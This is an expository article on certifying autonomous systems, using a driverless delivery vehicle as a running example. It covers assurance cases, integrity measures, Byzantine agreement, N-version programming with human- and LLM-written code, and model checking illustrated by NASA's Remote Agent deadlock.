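# Certifying the integrity of autonomous systems: consistent decisions, monitoring, diagnosis and recovery

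## What integrity means and what a certificate claims

An autonomous system makes its own decisions and acts on them without human supervision or control. Examples include driverless cars, some drones, some warehouse robots, and software agents in which a language model plans and carries out a task. Where lives or property are at stake, a regulator or another authority usually has to approve the system before anyone deploys it. The approval depends on beliefs about the system and its surroundings, for example that the sensors work, that the software is the version the engineers tested, and that the streets resemble those in the trials. Certifying the integrity of an autonomous system means giving the authority good reason to think that these beliefs will stay true in service, and that the system will reach a safe condition if one of them becomes false.

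The running example is a small driverless delivery vehicle. It travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h), brakes at 5 m/s², and must stop for obstacles. A camera and a radar feed a perception program, which maintains a world model, the vehicle's internal picture of where things are. A planner uses this model to decide where to drive and when to brake. A much simpler controller, the fallback, can do little except steer to the kerb and stop.

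### Claims, evidence and argument

*Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) describes certification as a judgement that deploying a particular system in a particular setting carries no unacceptable risk. Certification has three elements. The claims name the harms under consideration and the acceptable degree of risk. The evidence is the results of analyses, reviews and tests. The argument explains why that evidence shows that the claims are true. For the delivery vehicle, one claim might be that it strikes a pedestrian less than once in a stated number of hours. Brake tests would be part of the evidence, and the argument would have to explain why tests on dry asphalt support a claim about wet streets.

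Regulators have traditionally worked from standards. Under DO-178B, the guideline for airborne software when Rushby wrote, developers followed prescribed processes and produced prescribed evidence, including a demanding form of test coverage. The claims and the argument stayed largely implicit. Rushby notes that it is unclear whether the coverage tests support a claim of adequate testing, of good requirements or of the absence of unintended functions. This kind of approval has worked well in fields that change slowly, because long experience makes up for the missing argument. It suits new kinds of systems much less well. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) observe in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that most existing standards contain little or nothing about autonomy or uncertainty.

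Alternatively, the developer writes out the full argument as an assurance case, and the authority or a delegated third party evaluates it. This approach became established in the United Kingdom after inquiries into several petrochemical disasters. An explicit argument lets the developer tailor the evidence to the system, but it makes the certifier's job harder, because the certifier must judge whether the argument is sound rather than just check that the required documents exist.

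Fisher and colleagues define certification more narrowly, as an independent body's finding that a system complies with regulations, and they call this a legal assessment, not a scientific one. But if the regulations don't cover how software should treat an object it cannot classify, the delivery vehicle could comply with all of them and still be dangerous. Certification here therefore means, more broadly, a judgement by a body entitled to make it that deploying a given system in a given setting poses acceptable risk.

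### Three established senses of integrity

Engineers use "integrity" in several ways. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines it as the "absence of improper system alterations". Security specialists usually use it more narrowly, to mean preventing unauthorised changes to information. The broader definition also covers physical damage and actions that block a correct update. An intruder who edits the delivery vehicle's map violates integrity in both senses, while a voltage spike that corrupts the map violates it only in the broader sense.

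In navigation, integrity is a measure of the trust that a user can place in a position fix, and it includes the system's ability to give a timely warning when nobody should rely on it. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an entry in the European Space Agency's reference work on satellite navigation, makes this precise with four quantities:

- The alert limit is the largest position error that the application tolerates without an alert.
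- The time to alert is the longest permissible delay between the moment the error goes out of tolerance and the alarm.
- The integrity risk is the probability that, at any moment, the error exceeds the alert limit.
- The protection level is a statistical bound on the error, which the true error exceeds with a probability no greater than the target integrity risk.

An aircraft in normal flight cannot know its true position error, so its equipment computes a bound on that error, called the protection level, and compares it with the alert limit. If the protection level is larger, the equipment marks the system unavailable, even though the actual error may be tiny. The dangerous case is when the true error exceeds the alert limit but the system is still marked available, which Navipedia calls hazardously misleading information. Integrity requirements are also far stricter than accuracy requirements.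 Civil aviation tends to measure accuracy at the 95th percentile of errors, whereas integrity requirements range from 99.999% to 99.9999999%.

In *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Gyagenda and Roth (2023) extend these quantities from navigation to everything a robot has to do well, such as keeping its lane or holding its speed. For sideways position they set an alert limit of 0.57 m on motorways and 0.29 m in built-up areas. A hypothetical vehicle with a protection level of 0.30 m would therefore qualify on the motorway but miss the limit in built-up areas by a centimetre. The scheme's advantage is that a computer can repeat this comparison many times a second to check whether the vehicle is good enough to drive where it is. There is some reason to doubt the numbers, however. For the gravest hazards the scheme tolerates 10 dangerous failures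 per billion hours. It assumes that errors follow a normal distribution and sets the bound at about 5.73 standard deviations, which covers 99.999999% of errors. Real perception errors may not follow that distribution at such extremes, where data are scarce. The calculation also treats a rate per hour as if it were a share of individual errors, although a controller that updates 150 times a second generates 540,000 errors an hour.

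The third sense comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. The standard, as reproduced in Johnson's *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*, defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its safety functions satisfactorily under the stated conditions over a stated period. The standard sorts requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The ranges below, which Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* also sets out, depend on how often the function has to act.

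| Level | Probability of failure on demand (function rarely needed) | Dangerous failures per hour (function needed often or continuously) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

These figures apply to random hardware failures. Mistakes in a specification or program have no meaningful failure rate of this kind, according to the software company itemis, so IEC 61508 also sets requirements for the development process, which grow stricter with each level. A SIL for the delivery vehicle's brake circuit therefore doesn't indicate how often the perception program will overlook a child. The 2010 edition of the standard is due to be replaced. Voting on a third edition, whose scope includes a clarification on artificial intelligence, closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC,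 2026).

One definition can cover all three senses. From here on, integrity means that a system's state, world model and decisions satisfy the assumptions on which its certificate rests. An integrity violation is any event that breaks one of those assumptions, whether the cause is a fault, an attack or an unforeseen situation. An improper alteration is a violation because the certifier assumed an unaltered system. A position error beyond the protection level is a violation because the planner's safety depends on that bound. A safety integrity level fits a little differently because it is a number that limits how often an assumption, such as "the brakes respond when commanded", may fail. The definition also covers a case that "absence of improper alterations" leaves out. Rushby points to software that stays the same while its surroundings change. For example, if a city repaints its lane markings,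 the delivery vehicle's certificate may no longer apply, even though nobody has altered the vehicle.

### How a fault becomes a failure

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish three words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

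Suppose a film of dirt settles on the delivery vehicle's camera window. The dirt is a fault. If it makes the perception program place a parked van ten metres too far away, the wrong distance in the world model is an error. If the vehicle then brakes too late, that is a failure. Many errors never cause a failure, for example because the street is empty or the radar's reading overrides the camera's. Some faults, such as a mistake in a part of the program that seldom runs, lie dormant for years until a particular input activates them.

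The chain repeats at every level of a system. When the perception program sends the planner a wrong distance, the perception program has failed, and its failure is an external fault for the planner. The component that visibly misbehaves is therefore often not the one that needs repair. A system can also fail while fully meeting its specification, because the definition counts a service as failed if the specification described the function inadequately.

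### Safety, liveness and deadlines

Whether anyone can catch a violation in time depends on the kind of requirement it breaks. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of runs. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning σ such that σβ lies outside P for every continuation β, so nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has at least one continuation β for which αβ lies in P, so the good thing remains possible whatever has happened so far.

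"The vehicle never touches a pedestrian" is a safety property, and "the vehicle eventually delivers the parcel" is a liveness property. Many requirements are neither, such as "the hatch stays locked until the vehicle reaches the customer, and it does reach the customer". Alpern and Schneider proved that every such property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part is the smallest safety property that contains P. The liveness part contains all runs except those that satisfy the safety part but not P.

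*Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) distinguishes safety properties, which a finite record can always falsify, from liveness properties, which no finite record can falsify. A monitor, a component that watches a running system and reports violations, only ever has a finite record, so it can enforce only safety properties.

Adding a deadline can get around that restriction, which matters because many accidents begin when something fails to happen. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. Two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between tanks, and both had known faults. The one that the system judged healthier issued correct commands but could not transmit them, and the backup stayed idle because the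 computers did not report that both had failed. This violated the requirement that "the pumps eventually move fuel", which is a liveness property. Rushby, who recounts the case, replaces it with "the pumps activate at least once per hour". This is a safety property because a finite record of one hour without pumping shows a violation that later pumping cannot undo.

The conversion works because time always advances, so every deadline eventually arrives. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, formalizes this and finds that a response required within a fixed time has many characteristics of safety. For the delivery vehicle, no monitor can check "stop after detecting an obstacle", but a monitor can check "come to rest within a stated number of seconds of detecting an obstacle".

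### The certificate as an implication

Rushby proposes writing the core of an assurance case as a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

Here S is the system or its design, R is the requirement, and A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions under which S satisfies R. The symbol ⊢ means "proves". For the delivery vehicle, R could be "the vehicle never hits an obstacle in its path", with assumptions such as these:

- A₁: the perception program reports every obstacle at or beyond a stated distance.
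- A₂: the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s².
- A₃: braking begins within a stated time of the report.
- A₄: the speed never exceeds 15 m/s.

Some proponents of assurance cases would instead base certification on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a conclusion carries a qualifier such as "presumably". Rushby replies that doubts about a machine are doubts about facts, which engineers can write down as further assumptions, and that automated proof tools cannot work with such qualifiers. His reply is persuasive up to a point, but it depends on someone thinking of the relevant assumption.

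When an assumption fails, the theorem is still true but no longer gives any reason to believe R. R may still hold. For example, weak brakes do no harm on an empty road. The right response to a violation therefore ranges from logging it to stopping immediately. On 1 August 2005, a violation was harmful on a Boeing 777 near Perth. The restart algorithm for its air data and inertial reference unit assumed at most one faulty accelerometer, but the unit restarted with two. The autopilot then responded to essentially random inputs, and the aircraft made a series of wild excursions. In Rushby's view, monitoring that assumption directly would not have been feasible, because a system cannot always tell which of its components are faulty.

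The formula also provides a way to classify techniques for protecting integrity. Some techniques prove the implication: theorems about agreement among redundant computers, formal verification of decision-making software, and contracts that state what each component assumes and what it guarantees to the next. Others check the assumptions. Simulation and testing do this before deployment. During operation, monitors check whether the assumptions hold, and diagnosis identifies which one has failed. The remaining techniques respond to a failed assumption by restarting a component, returning software to an earlier saved state or handing control to a fallback.

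Suppose dirt on the delivery vehicle's camera window makes a parked van ahead look too distant. A monitor detects a fault when it compares the camera's distance with the radar's and finds a gap larger than the certificate allows. The gap does not identify the cause, which could be dirt on the camera, a stray reflection picked up by the radar, or a slip in the clock that aligns the two. To diagnose the fault, the vehicle checks each sensor's readings against its own motion. The parked van should draw nearer at the speed the wheels report, and only the radar's readings match. To recover, the vehicle may continue on radar alone at lower speed if the certificate covers this. Otherwise the fallback brings it to rest at the kerb, which is its minimal risk condition.

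The steps can overlap. Braking may start before the diagnosis is complete, since slowing down is sensible whichever sensor is wrong. But the fallback must receive control while it can still avoid the van. After the handover, a different implication supports the safety claim. It has the fallback in place of the planner and, if the system is well designed, fewer assumptions.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

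A proof shows whether R follows from the assumptions for a mathematical model of the system. It covers every run of that model, including runs that nobody would think to test, but it does not show whether the model matches the real vehicle. Simulation shows how the software behaves in many situations, including some too rare or too dangerous to stage, but its results are affected by any flaw in the simulated sensors and streets. In a controlled experiment, engineers change one thing, such as the amount of dirt on the camera window, and measure what the real vehicle does. They learn whether a particular assumption holds under the conditions they chose. Gyagenda and Roth point out that even after extensive testing, past performance cannot guarantee future performance, because the properties of a complex system drift. Service records show how often assumptions fail in ordinary use, including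 assumptions that nobody wrote down. These records accumulate only after deployment, and the most informative entries are accidents and near misses.

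## Theory and experiment on agreement between redundant decision-makers

Every certificate assumes that the system's computers work, but chips fail and programs contain mistakes. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease knew of only two remedies: using intrinsically reliable components, or having several processors compute the same result and taking a majority vote. Engineers call each processor together with its program a channel.

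Two channels are enough to detect a failure. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the slat and flap control of the Airbus A310, in which two different programs run on separate microprocessors. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects after a delay, and the crew can still land safely. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. With three channels, the system can keep operating because the two healthy channels outvote the faulty one.

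If each of three channels fails independently on a fraction p of decisions, the majority fails on 3p² − 2p³ of them. When p is one in a thousand, that is about three in a million. This gain depends on healthy channels giving the same answer and faulty channels not failing together, neither of which is easy to guarantee.

### Why correct channels can disagree

Suppose the delivery vehicle's planner brakes the vehicle when an obstacle is less than 30 m away and otherwise holds its speed constant. At 15 m/s the vehicle needs 22.5 m to stop, and the other 7.5 m allow for half a second's delay. Two teams write the planner separately. From the same sensor readings, one program computes a distance of 29.99 m and the other 30.01 m, because they do the arithmetic in a different order and round at different points. Both values are as accurate as the specification requires. But the first program commands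 5 m/s² of braking and the second commands none, so a voter that tolerates only small differences between outputs cannot reconcile them.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, identified this difficulty and showed that versions which compare the results of finite-precision calculations cannot be guaranteed to reach consistent decisions. With three channels, a single comparison always produces a majority, since at least two must agree, but a second comparison can split that majority. Suppose two programs decide to brake and the third does not. The two must then choose between gentle and full braking according to whether the obstacle is moving faster than 2 m/s, and they compute its speed as 1.99 and 2.01 m/s. The voter receives three different commands and has no majority, although no program contains a fault and a vehicle with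 a single program would not have had this problem.

Adding a tolerance, so that any distance within 5 cm of 30 m counts as "near", only moves the threshold to 30.05 m, where 30.04 and 30.06 cause the same disagreement. Rounding to the nearest 10 cm moves it to 29.95 m. The textbook chapter *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues* gives a theorem by Brilliant and colleagues that rules out every remedy of this kind. If a procedure always maps two whole numbers that differ by less than some margin to the same value, without communication between the programs, it must map all numbers to one constant. If 0 and 1 must share a value, and so must 1 and 2, and so on, then all numbers share it.

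Exchanging values solves the problem as long as every channel receives the same set. If three channels hold 29.98, 29.99 and 30.01, each can take the median, 29.99, and all three will brake. But the programs must then compute the same intermediate quantity at the same stage, which limits how differently the teams can design them. Alternatively, each channel can flag when one of its comparisons was too close to be reliable, and the voter can temporarily exclude that channel. This leaves fewer votes to outweigh a real fault.

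How long a disagreement lasts depends on what information the programs retain. If the vehicle is approaching a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s, the estimate of 30.01 m falls below 30 m in less than a millisecond. An aircraft's flight mode may depend on height, and channels that choose different modes will soon agree again if they keep checking the height. But if one channel decides, on a borderline test, that a sensor has failed and ignores it from then on, the other channels may never reach the same decision, and the system may never regain consensus. The only practical solution the chapter offers for such cases is a backup or fail-safe system.

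Hysteresis, which means using separate thresholds for starting and stopping an action, keeps a channel from switching back and forth near a threshold, but it does not make two channels agree. Suppose braking starts when the gap to the vehicle ahead falls below 30 m and ends only when it exceeds 32 m. A channel whose estimate hovers around 30 m will not keep switching the brakes on and off. But if the vehicle is following a van at almost exactly 30 m, one channel may start to brake while the other does not. If the gap then widens to 31 m, the first channel continues braking and the second still does not. Hysteresis can therefore prolong a disagreement unless the channels also exchange their states.

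### Agreeing on an input when a participant may be faulty

The exchange itself can fail. A damaged radar might send "obstacle" to one computer and "clear" to another. Connecting both computers to the same wire doesn't prevent this, because a faulty unit can put out a marginal voltage that one computer reads as 1 and the other as 0. Lamport and colleagues required that all healthy receivers use the same value and that, if the sender is healthy, this value be the one it sent. They proved that with ordinary messages, tolerating f participants that may send conflicting information requires at least 3f + 1 participants in total. Engineers call such faults Byzantine, after the story in their paper of Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors.

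An example with a radar and two computers, A and B, shows why three participants cannot tolerate one such fault. In the first case, the radar is healthy and sends "obstacle" to both computers, but B is faulty and relays "clear" to A. A must act on "obstacle", because that is what the healthy radar sent. In the second case, the radar is faulty and sends "obstacle" to A and "clear" to B, and B correctly relays "clear" to A. A has received the same messages as in the first case, so it must again act on "obstacle". By the same reasoning, B must act on "clear". The two healthy computers then use different values, which violates the requirement that they agree.

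The general result follows from the three-participant case. If 3f participants could tolerate f faults, three participants could each simulate f of them and together tolerate one fault, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues showed that approximate agreement, such as agreeing on a time to within ten minutes, is just as hard as exact agreement.

A system of one radar and three computers can tolerate one fault. The radar sends its value to each computer, each computer relays it to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three values it holds. If the radar is healthy and one computer sends false values, each healthy computer still has two correct values out of three. If the radar is faulty, all three computers are healthy and relay correctly, so they hold the same three values and reach the same result, using a default if there is no majority. This takes nine messages. The corresponding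 procedure for two faults needs seven participants and 156 messages.

The proof that this procedure works rests on three assumptions:

- Every message that a participant sends arrives unaltered.
- The receiver knows who sent it.
- The receiver can detect that a message is missing.

Each of these imposes requirements on the hardware. A broken link counts as one of the f faults. Detecting a missing message requires clocks that stay synchronised and a known limit on delays, and keeping the clocks synchronised despite faults is as hard as the original problem.

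With signed messages, agreement is possible with any number of faulty participants, provided that nobody can forge a healthy participant's signature or alter a signed message undetected. In the example with three participants, computers A and B exchange the signed reports they received. If two reports with the radar's signature contradict each other, the radar is faulty, and both computers apply the same default. A simple arithmetic code can serve as the signature against random malfunctions, but protection against an intelligent attacker requires cryptography.

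Participants can agree on a false value. A radar that reports "clear" to all of them when a child is in the road satisfies both requirements, so a vehicle also needs a second kind of sensor. The theorem also does not help if all the computers run a program with the same mistake, because it applies only when the number of faulty participants is limited, whatever the cause of the faults.

### Do independently written programs fail independently?

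N-version programming is meant to deal with shared mistakes. Separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification, and the system votes on their outputs. The expected benefit rests on the assumption that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out common mistakes. The experimenters then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared 241 outputs per input with those of a trusted reference program.

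Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of inputs with multiple failures would have been 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The observed number is about 100 standard deviations higher. Failures that share a cause in this way are called common-cause failures.

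Voting still helped, though much less than theory predicts. An average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson's counts of coincident failures imply that an average group of three, deciding by majority, would have failed on about 37. If the versions had failed independently, the figure would have been about one.

Some of the mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically equivalent but gives wrong results at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and all 37 of those failures coincided with failures of the first version. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others. They did not blame the specification,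 which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

Uneven difficulty across inputs is enough to cause coincident failures, even if the programmers never influence one another. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random half of the hard ones and on nothing else. Each version then fails on 0.5% of all inputs, and a given pair fails together on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.25% of all inputs. This is a hundred times the 0.0025% that would be expected if their failures were independent.

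The experiment started a long dispute. N-version programming pioneer Algirdas Avižienis and several of his former students objected that the programs were classroom work, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles, produced six versions in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

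In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the effectiveness of voting depends on whether failures coincide, not on whether faults look alike, and that different faults had often caused coincident failures in their programs. They found no evidence that the Los Angeles study had tested whether failures were independent. That study's 64-page specification had also prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left less room for different designs. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, did test for independence and also rejected it.

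The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence. It is less clear whether the effect would be as large in industry, since the programs were a few hundred lines long and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson limited the finding to the problem they had studied and did not conclude that N-version programming is useless.

US aviation practice allows critical systems no more than about one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment can justify assuming that redundant programs fail independently at this level of reliability, because coincident failures rare enough to be acceptable are also too rare to observe in a test of feasible length.

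### Separately trained models

Cost was the other obstacle to N-version programming, and language models have largely removed it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Each of 23 models, including now-superseded versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, wrote the program in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance test. When these 48 were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

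Using different languages hardly helped. Shape of Code counted the inputs on which at least two programs in the same language failed, and found 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. So on at least 416 of the 429 inputs, two or more programs failed in every language. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. This differs from Knight and Leveson's view of the same document, and it suggests that adding more programmers, human or artificial, won't fix a problem in the specification they all share.

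Voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. The paper presents this as strong evidence that the technique is useful. That is fair for the typical group, but the average fell only threefold, compared with about nineteenfold for the students' programs. The groups that failed contained programs that made the same mistakes.

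Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks, using 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. For each group of programs, they calculated how much reliability voting would add if failures were independent, and what share of that gain voting achieved. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the gain, raising the proportion of fully correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91. When all the programs came from the same model, the share fell below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of language or prompt.

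Models also share errors when they make judgements directly instead of writing programs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, whereas for human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters have errors of equal variance and pairwise correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts reduces the error variance to (1 + 2ρ)/3 of a single forecaster's. Averaging therefore removes more than half of the variance at a correlation of 0.2, but only 15% at 0.77.

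GPT-4o is an old model, but there is some reason to doubt that better models alone will solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, and found more agreement among accurate models and among those that share a developer or base architecture. Better models make fewer mistakes, but they may share a larger proportion of them. These studies cover code, forecasts and test questions. The relevant experiment for the delivery vehicle would run two suppliers' perception programs on the same difficult scenes and count how often both miss the same pedestrian.

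### When the rules themselves conflict

Channels can agree on every measurement and still choose different actions, because requirements conflict. For example, the delivery vehicle may come upon an obstacle too late to stop, so that it must either hit the obstacle or swerve across a double white line into an empty lane. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to settle such cases, developed for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule assigns every possible outcome a number, which is zero for full compliance and grows with the severity of the violation. A rulebook is a finite set of rules with an order of priority, which may leave some pairs of rules unranked.

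Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less. If "do not collide" ranks above "do not cross the double line", swerving is better because it does worse on the line rule but better on the higher-priority collision rule. Because violations have degrees, the rulebook can rank the options even when all of them are bad. For instance, if a collision with a person is unavoidable, the slowest impact least violates a rule that measures the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

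A drawback of strict priority is that the smallest improvement on a higher rule outweighs any amount of harm under a lower one. In another of the paper's examples, the vehicle must hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming car. If the rulebook ranks avoiding collisions for which the vehicle is at fault above avoiding those that others cause, the vehicle hits the object. The right ranking is a question of ethics and law, and the authors would ideally leave such priorities to national regulation after public debate.

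An incomplete order leaves some choices open. Censi and colleagues consider a vehicle with an obstacle in its way and four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked | Crosses lane boundary | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| b | no | no | yes | second shortest |
| c | no | yes | no | second longest |
| d | no | yes | no | longest |

Avoiding blockage has the highest priority and a short path the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance lie between them, and neither outranks the other. Path a comes last because it is blocked, and c beats d because it is shorter. But b and c cannot be compared, because b is better on lane keeping and c is better on clearance. The same holds for b and d. Ranking lane keeping above clearance makes b the best path, while the opposite ranking makes c the best. Adding a priority in this way provably never reverses a strict preference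 already in the rulebook, so a national regulator could refine an international rulebook without undoing it.

When a specification does not rank two paths, b and c, developers are free to choose either. This freedom has been regarded as an advantage, but it is a drawback for redundant channels, because one planner may choose b and another c, both in full compliance, and the voter cannot tell this from a fault. The developer therefore needs to complete the ranking, or give all channels the same tie-breaking rule, before deployment. Even a complete ranking does not remove the consistent comparison problem. If the minimum clearance is 1 m and two channels compute 0.99 m and 1.01 m for the same path, only the first counts a violation, so the channels must still agree on the measurement before they rank the paths.

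## Formal verification of decision-making software

Voting cannot correct a mistake in decision logic that all the channels share, and tests may miss it. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program, or a model of it, meets a stated requirement in every case. It can prove the certificate's implication, A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R, for the decision-making software.

### Three methods

A model checker takes a description of a system, normally with a finite number of states, and a requirement in temporal logic, a notation for words such as "always" and "eventually". It explores every state the system can reach. It reports that the requirement holds if no run breaks it, and otherwise returns a counterexample, a step-by-step path from the starting state to the violation. Fisher and colleagues describe these paths as excellent maps for debugging. They also warn that the result is only as accurate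 as the description and the requirement, and that it is easy to build a model too large to analyse. Twenty variables with ten values each allow 10²⁰ combinations.

Unlike a monitor, a model checker can check liveness properties, which require that some event eventually happens. In a system with finitely many states, an endless run must revisit a state, so the checker searches for a reachable loop in which the required event never happens.

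A theorem prover takes a theorem about the system, along with definitions and axioms. A user guides the derivation and the software checks every step, producing a proof that anyone can replay. This method can handle infinitely many states, such as all possible speeds and distances of two aircraft. But it requires more expertise than the alternatives, and a failed attempt does not yield a counterexample.

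Neural-network verification takes in a trained network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It returns a proof that the condition holds over the whole range, an input that violates it, or no answer. Suppose a toy network converts the distance d to an obstacle, in metres, into a braking command y between 0 and 10:

y = max(0, 40 − d) − max(0, 30 − d)

The requirement is that y is at least 5 whenever d is between 0 and 30. A quick method bounds each term separately. The first lies between 10 and 40 and the second between 0 and 30, so y lies between −20 and 40. This range is too wide to prove the requirement, because the method ignores that both terms depend on the same d. An exact method determines which terms are positive. Below 30 m both are, so y = (40 − d) − (30 − d) = 10, and the requirement holds. But a network with n such terms has up to 2ⁿ combinations of positive and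 zero terms, so practical tools split into cases only when the quick bounds are too loose.

### A bad sequence in seven states

Suppose the delivery vehicle's planner sleeps when it has nothing to do. It first checks for an unread obstacle report. If there is one, it brakes, and if not, it goes to sleep. A new report wakes the planner if it is asleep. The requirement is that the planner is never asleep while a report is unread. With a single obstacle, the program has seven reachable states:

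| State | Planner | Unread report | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | checking | no | 2 (finds nothing), 4 (report arrives) |
| 2 | about to sleep | no | 3 (falls asleep), 5 (report arrives) |
| 3 | asleep | no | 4 (report arrives and wakes it) |
| 4 | checking | yes | 6 (brakes) |
| 5 | about to sleep | yes | 7 (falls asleep) |
| 6 | braking | yes | none |
| 7 | asleep | yes | none |

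The model checker follows every arrow from state 1 and finds that the path 1, 2, 5, 7 ends in a state that breaks the requirement. On this path, the planner checks for reports and finds none, a report arrives, and the planner then goes to sleep. Because the wake-up signal was sent before the planner went to sleep, the planner does not wake, and the vehicle drives on towards the obstacle.

Tests would probably miss this fault because a report has to arrive between checking and sleeping, a gap that might last only a microsecond. The repair is to combine checking and falling asleep into a single step that nothing can interrupt. This removes states 2, 5 and 7, and the checker confirms that the remaining four are safe.

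### The Remote Agent

The same mistake stopped NASA's Remote Agent in 1999. Remote Agent was a program that planned and carried out activities on the probe Deep Space 1 without step-by-step commands from the ground. One of its three parts, the Executive, ran many tasks at once. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how a group at NASA's Ames Research Center analysed the Executive twice.

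In April and May 1997, while the software was still in development, the group modelled the part of the Executive that keeps tasks from making conflicting demands, for example when one task turns a camera on while another turns it off. A task first locks the condition it needs. If that condition later fails, a background process called the daemon must notice and interrupt the tasks that depend on it. The group reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model for the model checker SPIN and stated two requirements:

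- Every task releases its locks before it ends.
- If a locked condition fails, all tasks that rely on it eventually stop.

SPIN's searches covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took at most 20 seconds. Building the model took about twelve person-weeks. The work exposed five errors: one broke the first requirement, three broke the second, and the fifth only made some code run twice. In one of the serious errors, an event arrived after the daemon had checked for new events and found none, but before it went to sleep.

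The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. The next morning, with 70% of the objectives complete, its Executive stopped responding because two of its tasks were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. An event had arrived after one task checked for it but before that task suspended. More than 300 hours of system-level ground tests had never produced this sequence. The mission team found the cause that afternoon and completed the remaining objectives that Friday. They wrote a patch but did not send it, because they had not tested it enough and thought the deadlock was very unlikely to recur.

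The Ames group then tried to find the error independently over a weekend. Some members read the code, extracted about 700 suspicious lines and gave them to colleagues without saying where they suspected the problem was. By Sunday morning the colleagues had a small model in Java, and Java PathFinder, a tool that translated Java programs for SPIN, reported the deadlock.

This exercise was not completely blind, because the group knew that the failure involved communication between two processes, and members recognised the pattern from 1997. It is therefore better evidence that model checking can confirm a suspicion quickly than that it can search a whole spacecraft's software. The 1997 result is stronger, because the developers acknowledged that testing would not have found the errors it found. But a proof applies only to the version and part of the software that was modelled, and the 1997 work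 did not protect the mission because programmers wrote the faulty code after the first analysis, in a part of the Executive that nobody then checked.

### Verifying an agent's choices

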